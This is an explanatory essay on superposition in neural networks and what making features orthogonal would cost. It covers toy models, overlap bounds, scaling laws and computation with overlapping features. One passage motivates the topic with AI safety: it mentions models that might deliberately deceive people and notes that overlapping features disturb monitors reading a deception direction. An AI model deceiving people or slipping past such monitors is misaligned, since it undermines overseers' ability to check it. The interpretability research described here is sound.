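# The costs of imposing orthogonal concepts on neural networks that use superposition

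## What do superposition and orthogonal concept structure mean?

Superposition is a way for a neural network to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts share those dimensions, so changing one can disturb others. Some researchers who study the insides of neural networks would like to undo this sharing by making the concepts "orthogonal", or separate from one another. What the network would lose depends on what it gains from sharing and on what "orthogonal" means, because researchers use the word for at least four different things.

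### Features, directions and interference

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and a list of m numbers is a point in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a floppy ear. The usual working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside language models. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point near "queen", as if the space had one direction for gender and another for royalty.

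Let wᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length one, and let fᵢ be the strength with which the feature is present. The activation vector is the sum of all the directions, each scaled by its strength:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

We can read feature i back out by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ. The result is fᵢ plus interference, which is the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ over every other feature j. Interference vanishes when the other directions are orthogonal to wᵢ. It also vanishes on any input where the other features are absent, which is why feature sparsity (how rarely each feature is active) matters so much. For example, most sentences do not mention a given person, and most patches of an image contain no ear.

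A neuron is a single coordinate of the space in a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one feature and polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated ones. The paper adds that the distinction is blurry, because what one person considers a single feature, another may consider several related features.

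Under the definition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), a network uses superposition when each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can recover all the features to within a fixed error. The second condition is needed because overlap can make features unrecoverable. Two overlapping features could meet this definition even in a space with dimensions to spare, but the interesting case is when there are more features than dimensions, which makes some overlap unavoidable.

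### Five features in two dimensions

Most later work refers back to a very small network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions and then tries to restore it:

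h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The model multiplies Wx by the transpose of W, which gives the dot product of Wx with each feature's direction. It then adds a learned bias b and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to produce the output x′. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

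Without the ReLU, the network represents the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest, because the penalty for interference always outweighs the gain from representing another feature. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, it represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

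Opposite pairs are the easiest to understand. Two features share one line, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first is present, and a negative h means the second is. This reading fails only when both are present and cancel out. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected squared error for features that are either on or off, each on with probability p. Sharing the line gives an error of 2p², while keeping one feature and always reading the other as absent gives p. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and a much lower one when the features are rare.

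In a regular pentagon of unit-length feature directions, neighbors have a dot product of 0.31 and non-neighbors one of −0.81. If one feature is fully active, the five raw readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones but also lowers the active feature's reading to 0.69. If two non-neighboring features are fully active, each gets a raw reading of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them gets 0.62. After the bias and ReLU, the network outputs only the absent feature. The arrangement is still useful when such collisions are rare. With five independent features at 90% sparsity, two or more are active together on about 8% of inputs, compared with 26% at 80% sparsity.

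Elhage and colleagues think superposition probably carries over to real networks, but they are much less sure that the tidy polygons do.

Two dimensions also make the problem look worse than it is. A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually orthogonal directions, but if small dot products are allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±0.016. Once features outnumber dimensions, the total overlap still can't fall below a certain minimum, and many tiny overlaps can add up.

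### Four things called "orthogonal"

In the geometric sense, features are orthogonal when their directions are at right angles, so reading one feature picks up no signal from another. Some researchers instead decorrelate activations, which means removing the statistical tendency of two coordinates to rise and fall together. A third aim is for each neuron to represent one concept. Researchers who study disentangled representations assume that a few independent factors, such as an object's lighting and rotation, generate the network's input data, and they try to give each factor its own coordinate or group of coordinates.

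A small example, which Shi and colleagues use to make part of this point, shows that a layer can consist entirely of polysemantic neurons and contain no superposition. Two features, f₁ and f₂, start on the axes of two neurons, so each neuron carries one feature. After both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the first neuron carries (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second carries (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both neurons are now polysemantic because each responds to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere and no information is lost. For example, adding the two activations and dividing by √2 recovers f₁ exactly.

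The covariance of the two rotated neurons is half the difference between the variances of f₁ and f₂. If the two features vary equally, the neurons are uncorrelated, even if the features tend to occur together, as smoke and fire do. If the features vary unequally, the neurons are correlated, even if the features are independent. In the pentagon, the five directions are spread evenly around the circle, so five independent features with equal variance produce two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. Testing the neurons for correlation therefore doesn't detect that every feature overlaps with every other.

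For independent features of equal variance, the cases compare like this:

| Sense of "orthogonal" | Two features on the neuron axes | The same two, rotated by 45° | Five features in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature directions at right angles | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uncorrelated activations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One concept per neuron | Yes | No | No |
| Independent factors in the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

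So a method that achieves one of these may not achieve the others, and a drawback measured for one may not apply to the others. In some parts of a network, one concept per neuron is not a meaningful goal. For example, the residual stream of a language model, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, has no nonlinear function that singles out its axes, so if you rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, the model computes the same thing.

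### Whether language models use superposition

The evidence that large language models use superposition is uneven. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, calls superposition in these models "a hypothesis, not an established fact".

The strongest evidence for superposition comes close to simple counting, because a language model has to distinguish more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined four families of open models and found strong superposition in the language-model head, the final layer that turns activations into predictions of the next token. As Shi and colleagues point out, this analysis treats tokens as the features and does not measure the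 middle layers. Those are the layers where one would look for concepts like deception.

The evidence is less direct further inside the network. Gurnee and colleagues looked for more than a hundred features in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, they found neurons that each fired for many unrelated word sequences, though combinations of a few such neurons could pick out a compound like "social security". In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single context, such as Python code. The early-layer pattern is what superposition would produce, but they did not try to identify more features than there were neurons.

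Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, give much larger numbers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million directions on one layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, deception and flattery. The researchers chose the dictionary sizes, and about 65% of the directions in the largest never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, so 34 million is not a count of the model's features. It is also unclear how much the standard scores prove, because Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that dictionaries whose directions were held close to random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of the usual tests.

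Polysemantic neurons gave rise to the superposition hypothesis, but they are its weakest support. A rotation can produce them without superposition, as Bereska and Gavves (2024) also note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. Some neurons may also appear polysemantic because they respond to a word's spelling rather than to unrelated concepts. In tests on words with several senses, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that about 57% of the input pairs activating supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word form.

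Superposition seems well established at the output end of language models. In the middle layers, it is the best available explanation, but no one has measured it directly.

### Why separate concepts, and what it might cost

Much of the interest in superposition comes from AI safety. Elhage and colleagues want good reason to believe that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but tests of its behavior cannot cover every situation. A complete list of the model's features might support stronger claims, including that certain mechanisms are absent.

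Overlap also interferes with monitoring, steering and removing features. A monitor that reads the direction for deception also picks up part of every active feature that overlaps with that direction. Steering the activations a distance δ along wⱼ shifts the reading of feature k by δ(wⱼ · wₖ). Removal can be worse. In the pentagon, projecting out one feature's direction removes about 65% of the squared length of the two features on the far side and leaves all four remaining features on a single line.

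The goal is to change one feature without altering the effects of the others. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf call this an isolated intervention in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026). They trained a language model to work with nearly orthogonal features and gave it a word problem about a man named Mike who writes letters. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the correct answer of 624 pages a year. This is only one selected example, but it shows what a successful intervention would look like.

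Safety does not strictly require orthogonal features. Elhage and colleagues would be equally happy to leave a model unchanged and identify its overlapping directions afterwards. Making the directions orthogonal is more invasive and could have drawbacks in four areas.

The obvious cost of imposing orthogonality is reduced capacity. Elhage and colleagues expected a model with a fixed number of neurons to perform much worse, because language models represent so many rare features, including facts about people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens. Generalization could also suffer if the overlap between features carries meaning. Prieto and colleagues show that interference between features that occur together can be constructive. In their model, the word "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that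 language models use alignment between important features to encode how concepts relate, rather than keeping those features nearly orthogonal.

Imposing orthogonality could help or hurt robustness, since overlapping directions may be part of why tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input can fool a network. The effect on later learning is the least obvious of the four, because rigidly separated concepts might protect what a network already represents or leave less shared structure for a new task to build on. Apart from reduced capacity, these effects are hard to demonstrate. Shi and colleagues found no general result showing that superposition improves generalization, robustness or the amount a network learns from each example.

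## How much can a network represent if its features may not overlap?

If features may not overlap, a network can represent only as many features as it has dimensions and must leave out the rest. Forbidding overlap therefore adds the error from the features left out, minus the error that overlap would have caused. We can calculate both in toy models. For language models the evidence is indirect, and there is less of it about how many features a network can compute than about how many it can store.

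### The smallest possible overlap

Take n features with unit-length directions in m dimensions, where n is larger than m. The information theorist Lloyd Welch proved in 1974 that at least two of these directions must have a dot product, ignoring its sign, of

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

or more. The proof is short. Write all the dot products into an n-by-n matrix, which has ones on its diagonal. Because the directions lie in m dimensions, the matrix has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, and these add up to n. The squares of all the entries add up to the squares of the eigenvalues, whose total is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal. That gives n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves n(n − m)/m, spread over n(n − 1) entries. So the self-coherence, the average squared dot product between different directions, is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), and the largest dot product is at least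 the square root of that.

The average squared dot product can reach its minimum when the directions are spread evenly over the space. The largest dot product reaches the Welch bound only if every pair of directions also overlaps equally. As Liu and colleagues note, this requires n to be no larger than m(m + 1)/2, and even then a suitable arrangement doesn't always exist. For example, five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions have an average squared dot product of 0.375, exactly the minimum. Their largest dot product is 0.81, above the Welch bound of 0.61, because two dimensions have room for only three directions with equal overlaps.

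When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m, the typical overlap of two random directions, and hardly depends on n. But adding features adds more overlaps. A feature's squared overlaps with all the others sum to at least (n − m)/m on average, which keeps growing with n.

### A thousand features in a hundred dimensions

Suppose a network like the one Elhage and colleagues built has to store 1,000 equally frequent features in 100 dimensions. Exactly one feature is active on each input, with a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, so the average squared strength is 4/3.

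With orthogonal storage, the network represents 100 features perfectly and drops the other 900. Nine times out of ten, the active feature is a dropped one, and the network outputs zero instead of the feature's strength. The average loss is 0.9 × 4/3 = 1.2.

If all 1,000 directions instead overlap equally, at the Welch bound of 0.095, an active feature of strength 2 adds at most 0.19 to the reading of any other feature. With a bias of −0.19, the ReLU sets all those false readings to zero. The bias also lowers the active feature's reading by 0.19, so the squared error is at most 0.19², or 0.036, which is about a thirtieth of the loss from orthogonal storage.

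Superposition helps here only because the ReLU and the bias filter out interference. Without them, the active feature would disturb the readings of the other 999 features. Each disturbance is small, but their squares add up to 9 times the active feature's squared strength, or 12 on average, which is ten times the error from dropping 900 features. In general, unfiltered interference causes n/m times as much error as leaving out the features that don't fit, so a purely linear network gains nothing from superposition.

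Equal overlaps are an idealization. A network may not find such an arrangement, but it doesn't need to. If the 1,000 directions are random, some pairs overlap much more than 0.095, so the bias has to be more negative. A rough calculation with a bias of −0.4 gives a loss of about 0.16.

| Storage of 1,000 features in 100 dimensions | Features represented | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 100 | 1.2 |
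| Equal overlaps, no ReLU or bias | 1,000 | 12 |
| Equal overlaps, ReLU and a bias of −0.19 | 1,000 | at most 0.036 |
| Random directions, ReLU and a bias of −0.4 | 1,000 | about 0.16 |

The example is generous to superposition in one respect, which is that two features are never active together.

### Why some overlap nearly always helps

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, give a simple argument that covers inputs with several active features. They start with a network that stores m features at right angles and drops the rest. They then ask whether the network would do better if it also stored one of the dropped features, in the direction opposite to a feature it already stores.

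Let E be the expected number of active features, so each of the n features is active with probability p = E/n. In an opposite pair, the network gains whenever the new feature is active and loses only when both features are active. The gain is therefore of order p, or E/n, while for independent features the loss is of order p², or E²/n².

If strengths are uniform between 0 and 2, the gain is 4p/3 − p² and the added interference is 4p²/3. The gain includes the −p² term because guessing a dropped feature's average value gives a smaller error than guessing zero. The extra feature is worth adding whenever p is below 4/7. With 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average, p is 0.005 and the gain is about 200 times the added interference.

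When features outnumber dimensions, strictly orthogonal storage is never the best a network can do for rare, independent and equally important features. The argument requires all of those conditions and a nonlinear readout. If features are active most of the time, the error from collisions outweighs the benefit of storing the extra feature. If the new feature is only a tenth as important as its partner, then by the same calculation, adding it helps only when p is below about 16%. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store two features in one dimension while varying the features' sparsity and relative importance. The networks switched abruptly between ignoring the extra feature, storing it in superposition and giving it the dimension to itself.

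The argument can fail for a particular pair of features if they are correlated. If two features always occur together, they interfere whenever either is active, so pointing them in opposite directions gains nothing. But the network can instead pair each one with a feature that is rarely active at the same time. Correlation therefore mostly affects which features should share a dimension and whether they should point in opposite or similar directions. In the extreme case where all features are always active together at a fixed strength, a single dimension can represent them all, as Guo and colleagues point out.

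The loss also measures only reconstruction error, so it does not reward a network for being easy to monitor or edit. Someone who wants to change one feature without affecting others could reasonably accept the extra error. But the argument does show that strict orthogonality increases reconstruction error in this setting.

### Several features at once

Representing every feature isn't always best for a network. Guo and colleagues trained networks of varying width m on 10,000 equally frequent features. Although the features were interchangeable, narrow networks gave some of them directions of substantial length and the rest almost no length. The number of represented features always exceeded m, so even these networks used superposition, but they left out the features whose interference would have been too harmful. As m grew, the networks left out fewer features, and eventually none.

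The width at which this happens is of order

E log(n/E)

The required width grows almost in proportion to the number of active features but only slowly with the total number. With 50 active features out of 10,000, the formula gives a width of about 265, which must still be multiplied by a constant that the theory does not determine exactly. The trained networks represented all 10,000 features at widths of 350 and above. Unequal frequencies raise the required width, and the rarest features are the last to get a direction.

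Overlapping storage has a smaller advantage over orthogonal storage when more features are active, but the advantage remains large. With a width of 1,000 and the same 10,000 features, orthogonal storage drops 9,000 of them. On an average input, 45 of the dropped features are active, for a total loss of about 60. Guo and colleagues' approximation for overlapping storage gives a loss of about 8. The ratio is roughly 7 to 1, compared with more than 30 to 1 in the idealized example with one active feature.

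These losses are averages, and someone who wants to read features reliably may want a guarantee. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks how many dimensions are enough to read every feature by a plain dot product, without a ReLU to clean up afterwards. If k features are active, their strengths are at most 1 and the directions are random, then

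m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

dimensions are enough to keep every reading within ε of its true value, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a million features, ten of them active, an error of at most 0.5 and a 99% chance of success, the formula gives about 1,530 dimensions. Orthogonal storage would need a million.

The probability in this result applies to a set of active features fixed in advance. If the readings have to be accurate for every possible combination of k features, the number of dimensions needed grows with k² instead of k. The average case may matter for a network's ordinary performance, but the worst case is more relevant for a monitor that must not fail even on unusual inputs, and superposition is less of an advantage in that case.

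### What scaling laws add

A language model's prediction loss falls regularly as the model gets larger, a pattern called a scaling law. Liu and colleagues argue that superposition is an important reason for this. They ran the most direct test of what happens to a toy model when superposition is suppressed. They also compared the toy model to real language models, but it is easy to read too much into that comparison.

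In the toy model, some features occur more often than others, as words do. Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With strong weight decay, the network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions, and these were the more frequent ones. When they made weight decay negative and modified it to push every feature's vector toward length one, the network represented nearly all the features. They could then compare networks that had different amounts of superposition but the same width and training data.

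Under weak superposition, the loss came almost entirely from the features that the network had not learned:

L ≈ (4/3) × (sum of the frequencies of the unrepresented features)

How quickly the loss fell with width depended on the feature frequencies in the data. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^a, with a greater than 1, the theory predicts a loss proportional to 1/m^(a − 1), where m is the width, when features far outnumber dimensions. For a = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 13%. The loss followed a power law only when the frequencies did.

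Under strong superposition, the loss was lower and fell roughly as 1/m, so doubling the width halved it. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, and measured exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three quite different frequency distributions. The Welch bound explains this, because the error comes from squared overlaps, and the typical squared overlap is about 1/m. The loss fell even faster only when a few features were much more frequent than the rest.

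They studied four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the final layer, the average squared overlap between token directions also fell roughly as 1/m. They fitted the models' prediction loss as a power of the width plus a constant for the loss that no model size would remove. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the toy model predicts. For Chinchilla, a model family from DeepMind, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

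This is good evidence that the two kinds of model follow similar laws, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if someone made a language model's features orthogonal. Liu and colleagues changed the amount of superposition only in the toy model. The wider language models were also deeper and had more parameters, so the fit can't separate the effects of width, depth and parameter count. They expect part of the loss to come from processing in the layers, and argue that this part happens to shrink at a similar rate.

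Superposition is also not the only possible explanation for an exponent near 1. Liu and colleagues mention another theory, in which loss is inversely proportional to width because many parts of a network do the same job and their errors average out. They consider that theory more relevant to networks with spare capacity, which is plausible, but the exponent alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

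Finally, the overlaps were measured only for tokens in the last layer. An intervention might leave the tokens alone and separate a few hundred concepts in a middle layer, and the scaling results can't be used to estimate how much that would hurt performance. Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. They offer this as an explanation for the faster training of nGPT, an architecture that keeps its vectors at unit length, but they did not test it.

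### One feature per neuron at no loss

The strongest evidence against a large loss in performance comes from another toy model. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that networks with mostly monosemantic neurons could perform as well as networks with mostly polysemantic ones.

Jermyn and colleagues used data with 512 features, of which eight were active on average. A fixed random projection compressed these into 64 input dimensions. The network passed the 64 numbers through a layer of 1,024 neurons and then had to restore all 512 features. To test the neurons, they presented the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature produced more than 99.9% of its total response.

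Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues noticed that monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so they started training with all biases near −1 and let them drift slowly upward. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, again with no noticeable increase in loss. In a related task, outputting the absolute values of features, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses.

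In these networks, polysemantic neurons were an accident of training that a better starting point could avoid. But the networks trained for monosemanticity did slightly worse than the others with 256 to 512 neurons, and did better only when they had more neurons than features. Adding neurons requires more computation, which Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset by removing many of the connections at random, a cruder method than those later used for sparse language models. This raised the loss so much that ordinary dense layers performed better for the same amount of computation.

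Suppose a layer of a language model needed 34 million features, the size of the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained. If each feature had its own neuron, and each neuron read from and wrote to a residual stream of 4,000 dimensions, the layer would have about 270 billion weights. A result that depends on having more neurons than features is therefore hard to apply directly to language models.

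The experiment also didn't remove superposition. The 512 features still shared 64 input dimensions, so by the Welch bound the largest overlap was at least 0.12, and the monosemantic neurons had to detect their features despite the interference. Like the filter in the earlier example, a typical neuron stayed inactive until its feature's apparent strength reached about 0.4, because weaker signals were likely to be interference from other features. When Jermyn and colleagues made features rarer, so that collisions were less common, this threshold fell to about 0.3. When they made features so common that about 128 were active at once, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

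Even the most monosemantic networks kept a small group of polysemantic neurons, 65 in the standard setup. Together these neurons raised every output slightly, in proportion to its apparent strength. This correction uses all 64 input dimensions, which explains why there are about 64 of these neurons.

A network can give nearly every feature its own neuron even when those features overlap in the space the neurons read from. In a transformer, the corresponding arrangement would be neurons that each represent one feature but read from and write to a residual stream where features overlap. This could make the neurons much easier to interpret, but changing one feature in the residual stream could still disturb others.

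### Computing with overlapping features

So far, the network has only had to store features and recover them. A real network also has to combine features into new ones. For example, it might detect a question in French by combining a feature for questions with one for French. If the new features also overlap, can the network still compute them, and how many neurons does the overlap save?

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that must detect whether both features are active in each pair of n on-or-off features. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. Each neuron adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it responds only if both features are active. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

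Hänni and colleagues' more efficient solution connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. A neuron responds if at least two features in its subset are active. No single neuron identifies a pair, but the network can average over all the neurons whose subsets contain both features. All of those neurons respond when both features are active, and only a few respond otherwise, because few features are active and they rarely fall into the same subsets. Hänni and colleagues prove that about n^(2/3) neurons are enough, up to logarithmic factors, even if the inputs already overlap. They also add layers that clean up accumulated errors, so a deep network of width m can imitate a circuit of width about m^1.5.

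The logarithmic factors can be large. In the simpler version of the proof, where the inputs don't overlap, the number of neurons grows with the eighth power of log n, where n is the number of features. For 1,000 features, this factor alone is about five million, ten times the number of neurons in the obvious solution. The theorem shows that overlapping computation needs fewer neurons once there are enough features, but it doesn't show this for 1,000 features. It also applies only to on-or-off features, with only a few active at once.

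Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove an upper limit on how many features a layer can compute. One of their tasks is to rearrange n features in a given order. A network needs different weights for each of the n! possible orders, so the weights must hold about n log n bits of information. A layer that connects m neurons to m others has m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m must be at least of order √(n log n), so m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. The same limit holds for detecting pairs, even if the network may make some errors. Adler and Shavit also describe a network for such tasks that comes within a small logarithmic factor of this limit, with features that overlap at every stage.

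A network can compute far fewer features than it can store, so banning overlap would remove less of its capacity than the exponential number of nearly orthogonal directions suggests. Ignoring constant factors, a layer of 4,000 neurons could compute at most about two million features in superposition, compared with 4,000 if each neuron computed one feature. The ban would therefore reduce the number of features by at most a factor of several hundred, and the reduction may be much smaller because a trained network may compute far fewer features than the maximum.

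The evidence on how close trained networks come to the theoretical limits is mixed. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear readout can extract the information about all pairs from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, so training might not have to find a delicate solution. Adler and Shavit report that later experiments found one of their techniques in small networks trained in the usual way. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trains a toy model on the same pair-detection problem, but the model does not approach the limits because it has plenty of weights and is short only of neurons.

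One supposed example of computation in superposition has probably turned out to be something else. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model that appeared to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. The natural comparison is a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, for an average loss of 0.083 per feature. The toy model did better than that. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the model's architecture. A fixed random embedding leaked a little of each input into the targets of the others, so the network's real task was to compute

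y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the leakage. The network was lowering its loss by fitting Mx. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, its advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. Within limits, more leakage produced a larger advantage. A network trained with leakage also returned to the ordinary loss as soon as they continued its training without it, which rules out the possibility that leakage had merely helped it find a good solution. They have not fully explained how the original network works, hence the "probably" in their title.

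The constructions of Hänni and colleagues and of Adler and Shavit still hold, because they are proven. But with clean targets and sparse inputs, training found nothing better than giving half of the functions a neuron each and ignoring the rest. In that case, a rule against sharing neurons would not have made the trained network perform worse.

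## What is lost when related concepts are forced apart?

The toy features so far were mostly independent, so overlap between them only caused errors. Real concepts are related. A text that mentions Christmas is more likely to mention December, and if the directions for the two words overlap, each word provides evidence for the other. Making the directions orthogonal removes this evidence along with the interference. How much this matters depends on whether the network has spare dimensions and whether the concepts still occur together when the network is used.

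### Two features that always occur together

Suppose two features always occur together and with equal strength. A network with a single dimension can give each of them a weight of 1/√2:

h = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

To read either feature, we multiply h by 1/√2 again, which gives (f₁ + f₂)/2. Half of this reading comes from the feature itself and half is interference from the other one. Since f₁ and f₂ are equal, the two halves add up to the feature's value. With orthogonal directions, the network would need two dimensions to represent both features, and if it had only one, it would have to drop a feature.

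When the first feature occurs alone with a strength of 1, the shared dimension returns one half for each feature, which is too low for the present one and too high for the absent one. If the second feature occurs alone instead, h is the same, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases. Two orthogonal directions would give the correct strengths both times.

If the network has only one dimension, the best arrangement depends on how often the features occur together. Let q be the share of non-empty inputs that contain both features, and suppose that each feature is equally likely to be the one that occurs alone. If all strengths are 1, the squared errors are:

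| Arrangement in one dimension | Both present | Only one present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, weights of 1/√2 | 0 | 1/2 | (1 − q)/2 |
| Opposite directions, with a ReLU | 2 | 0 | 2q |
| One feature kept, the other dropped | 1 | 0 or 1 | (1 + q)/2 |

Giving the features the same direction is better than giving them opposite directions when q is above one fifth, and it is never worse on average than dropping one. Suppose a network learns the shared direction from data where the features always occur together, and is then run on data where they never do. Its average error rises from 0 to 1/2, which is no worse than if it had dropped a feature. But it now gets both features wrong every time, whereas a network that had dropped one would still always get the other right.

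Aligned weights don't prove that features are correlated. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for two independent features in one dimension, in which both weights can settle near 1/√2 if the features are important and not very sparse. This makes sense because features active on most inputs often occur together by chance.

### How interference becomes part of the signal

Prieto and colleagues extend this reasoning to any number of features. They use the same kind of network as Elhage and colleagues but don't require the directions to have length one. Before the bias and ReLU, the reading of feature i is therefore the usual interference plus a signal of ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ instead of fᵢ.

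Suppose the features are so closely related that their values always lie in an m-dimensional subspace, which is what it means for their covariance matrix to have rank at most m. The best linear network with m dimensions then projects onto that subspace. Since every input already lies there, the projection leaves it unchanged, and signal and interference must add up to fᵢ. The interference is therefore exactly

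(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ

This interference is proportional to the signal and makes up the shortfall in it. In the example with two features, ‖wᵢ‖² is one half, so interference supplies the other half.

The projection also needs much smaller weights than a solution that uses a ReLU to filter out interference. In the ReLU solution, each feature's direction must have a length of about one for its signal to come through at full strength. The squared weights therefore add up to about n for n features, while those of a projection onto m dimensions add up to m. With 10,000 features and 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 for the ReLU solution and 200 for the projection. Weight decay penalizes squared weights, so it favors the projection.

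The same limit on total squared weight can explain both this result and the seemingly conflicting one from Liu and colleagues, whose experiments found that strong weight decay suppressed superposition. With a total squared weight of about m, a network can represent m separate features when the features are independent, or use m directions that many features share when they are correlated.

Real text is only approximately low-rank. A few shared patterns account for much of the variation, but the rest still produces harmful interference. A network can handle this by arranging features so that their overlaps mostly help and using a ReLU to remove the remaining harmful interference.

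### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. They represented each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that recorded which of these words appeared in it. They then trained autoencoders on about 1.6 million blocks to compress the lists into m dimensions and reconstruct them. The lists omit word order but preserve the natural correlations between words, and the true features are known.

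With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. A cluster of scientific words contained smaller clusters for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clustering was weaker at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored it. The names of the months formed a circle in calendar order, because January shares more passages with December and February than with August. Clusters and circles also appeared in a small transformer trained to list the words it had seen so far.

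A linear decoder could recover the months, explaining 98% of their variance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the network in which the circle appeared had 1,000 dimensions, and the names of the twelve months are frequent words that could each have had nearly a dimension of their own.

The word "Beatles" is a better test. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. On real passages, the network explained more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" appeared, and for 81% of the passages that contained it, the other words improved the reconstruction. For "Christmas" alone, the network output only 0.2, where the correct value is 1, and it relied on words like "December" to supply the rest. When those words appeared without "Christmas", the bias and ReLU suppressed most of the false signal.

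This is the two-feature example in real data, with the same weakness. The network underestimates "Christmas" in passages that lack the usual seasonal words. A monitor that reads a rare concept from overlapping directions could likewise give a low reading when the concept appears in an unfamiliar context. Sensible geometry doesn't prevent this. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly were in the right clusters, because it had learned roughly what they were about before it could tell them apart.

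Orthogonality does not worsen reconstruction when the network has enough dimensions. In a smaller experiment with twelve features whose correlations formed a ring, a ReLU network with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. With between six and ten, it used opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave every feature its own orthogonal direction and approached perfect reconstruction. The circle was then gone from the weights, so a network trained only to reconstruct its input can do so accurately without representing which features are neighbors.

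### Incidental and structural interference

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. Interference is incidental if the features are unrelated and share space only because they rarely occur together, like marine biology and abstract algebra. It is structural if the shared space represents how the features are related, as it might for the days of the week. They want to undo only the incidental kind.

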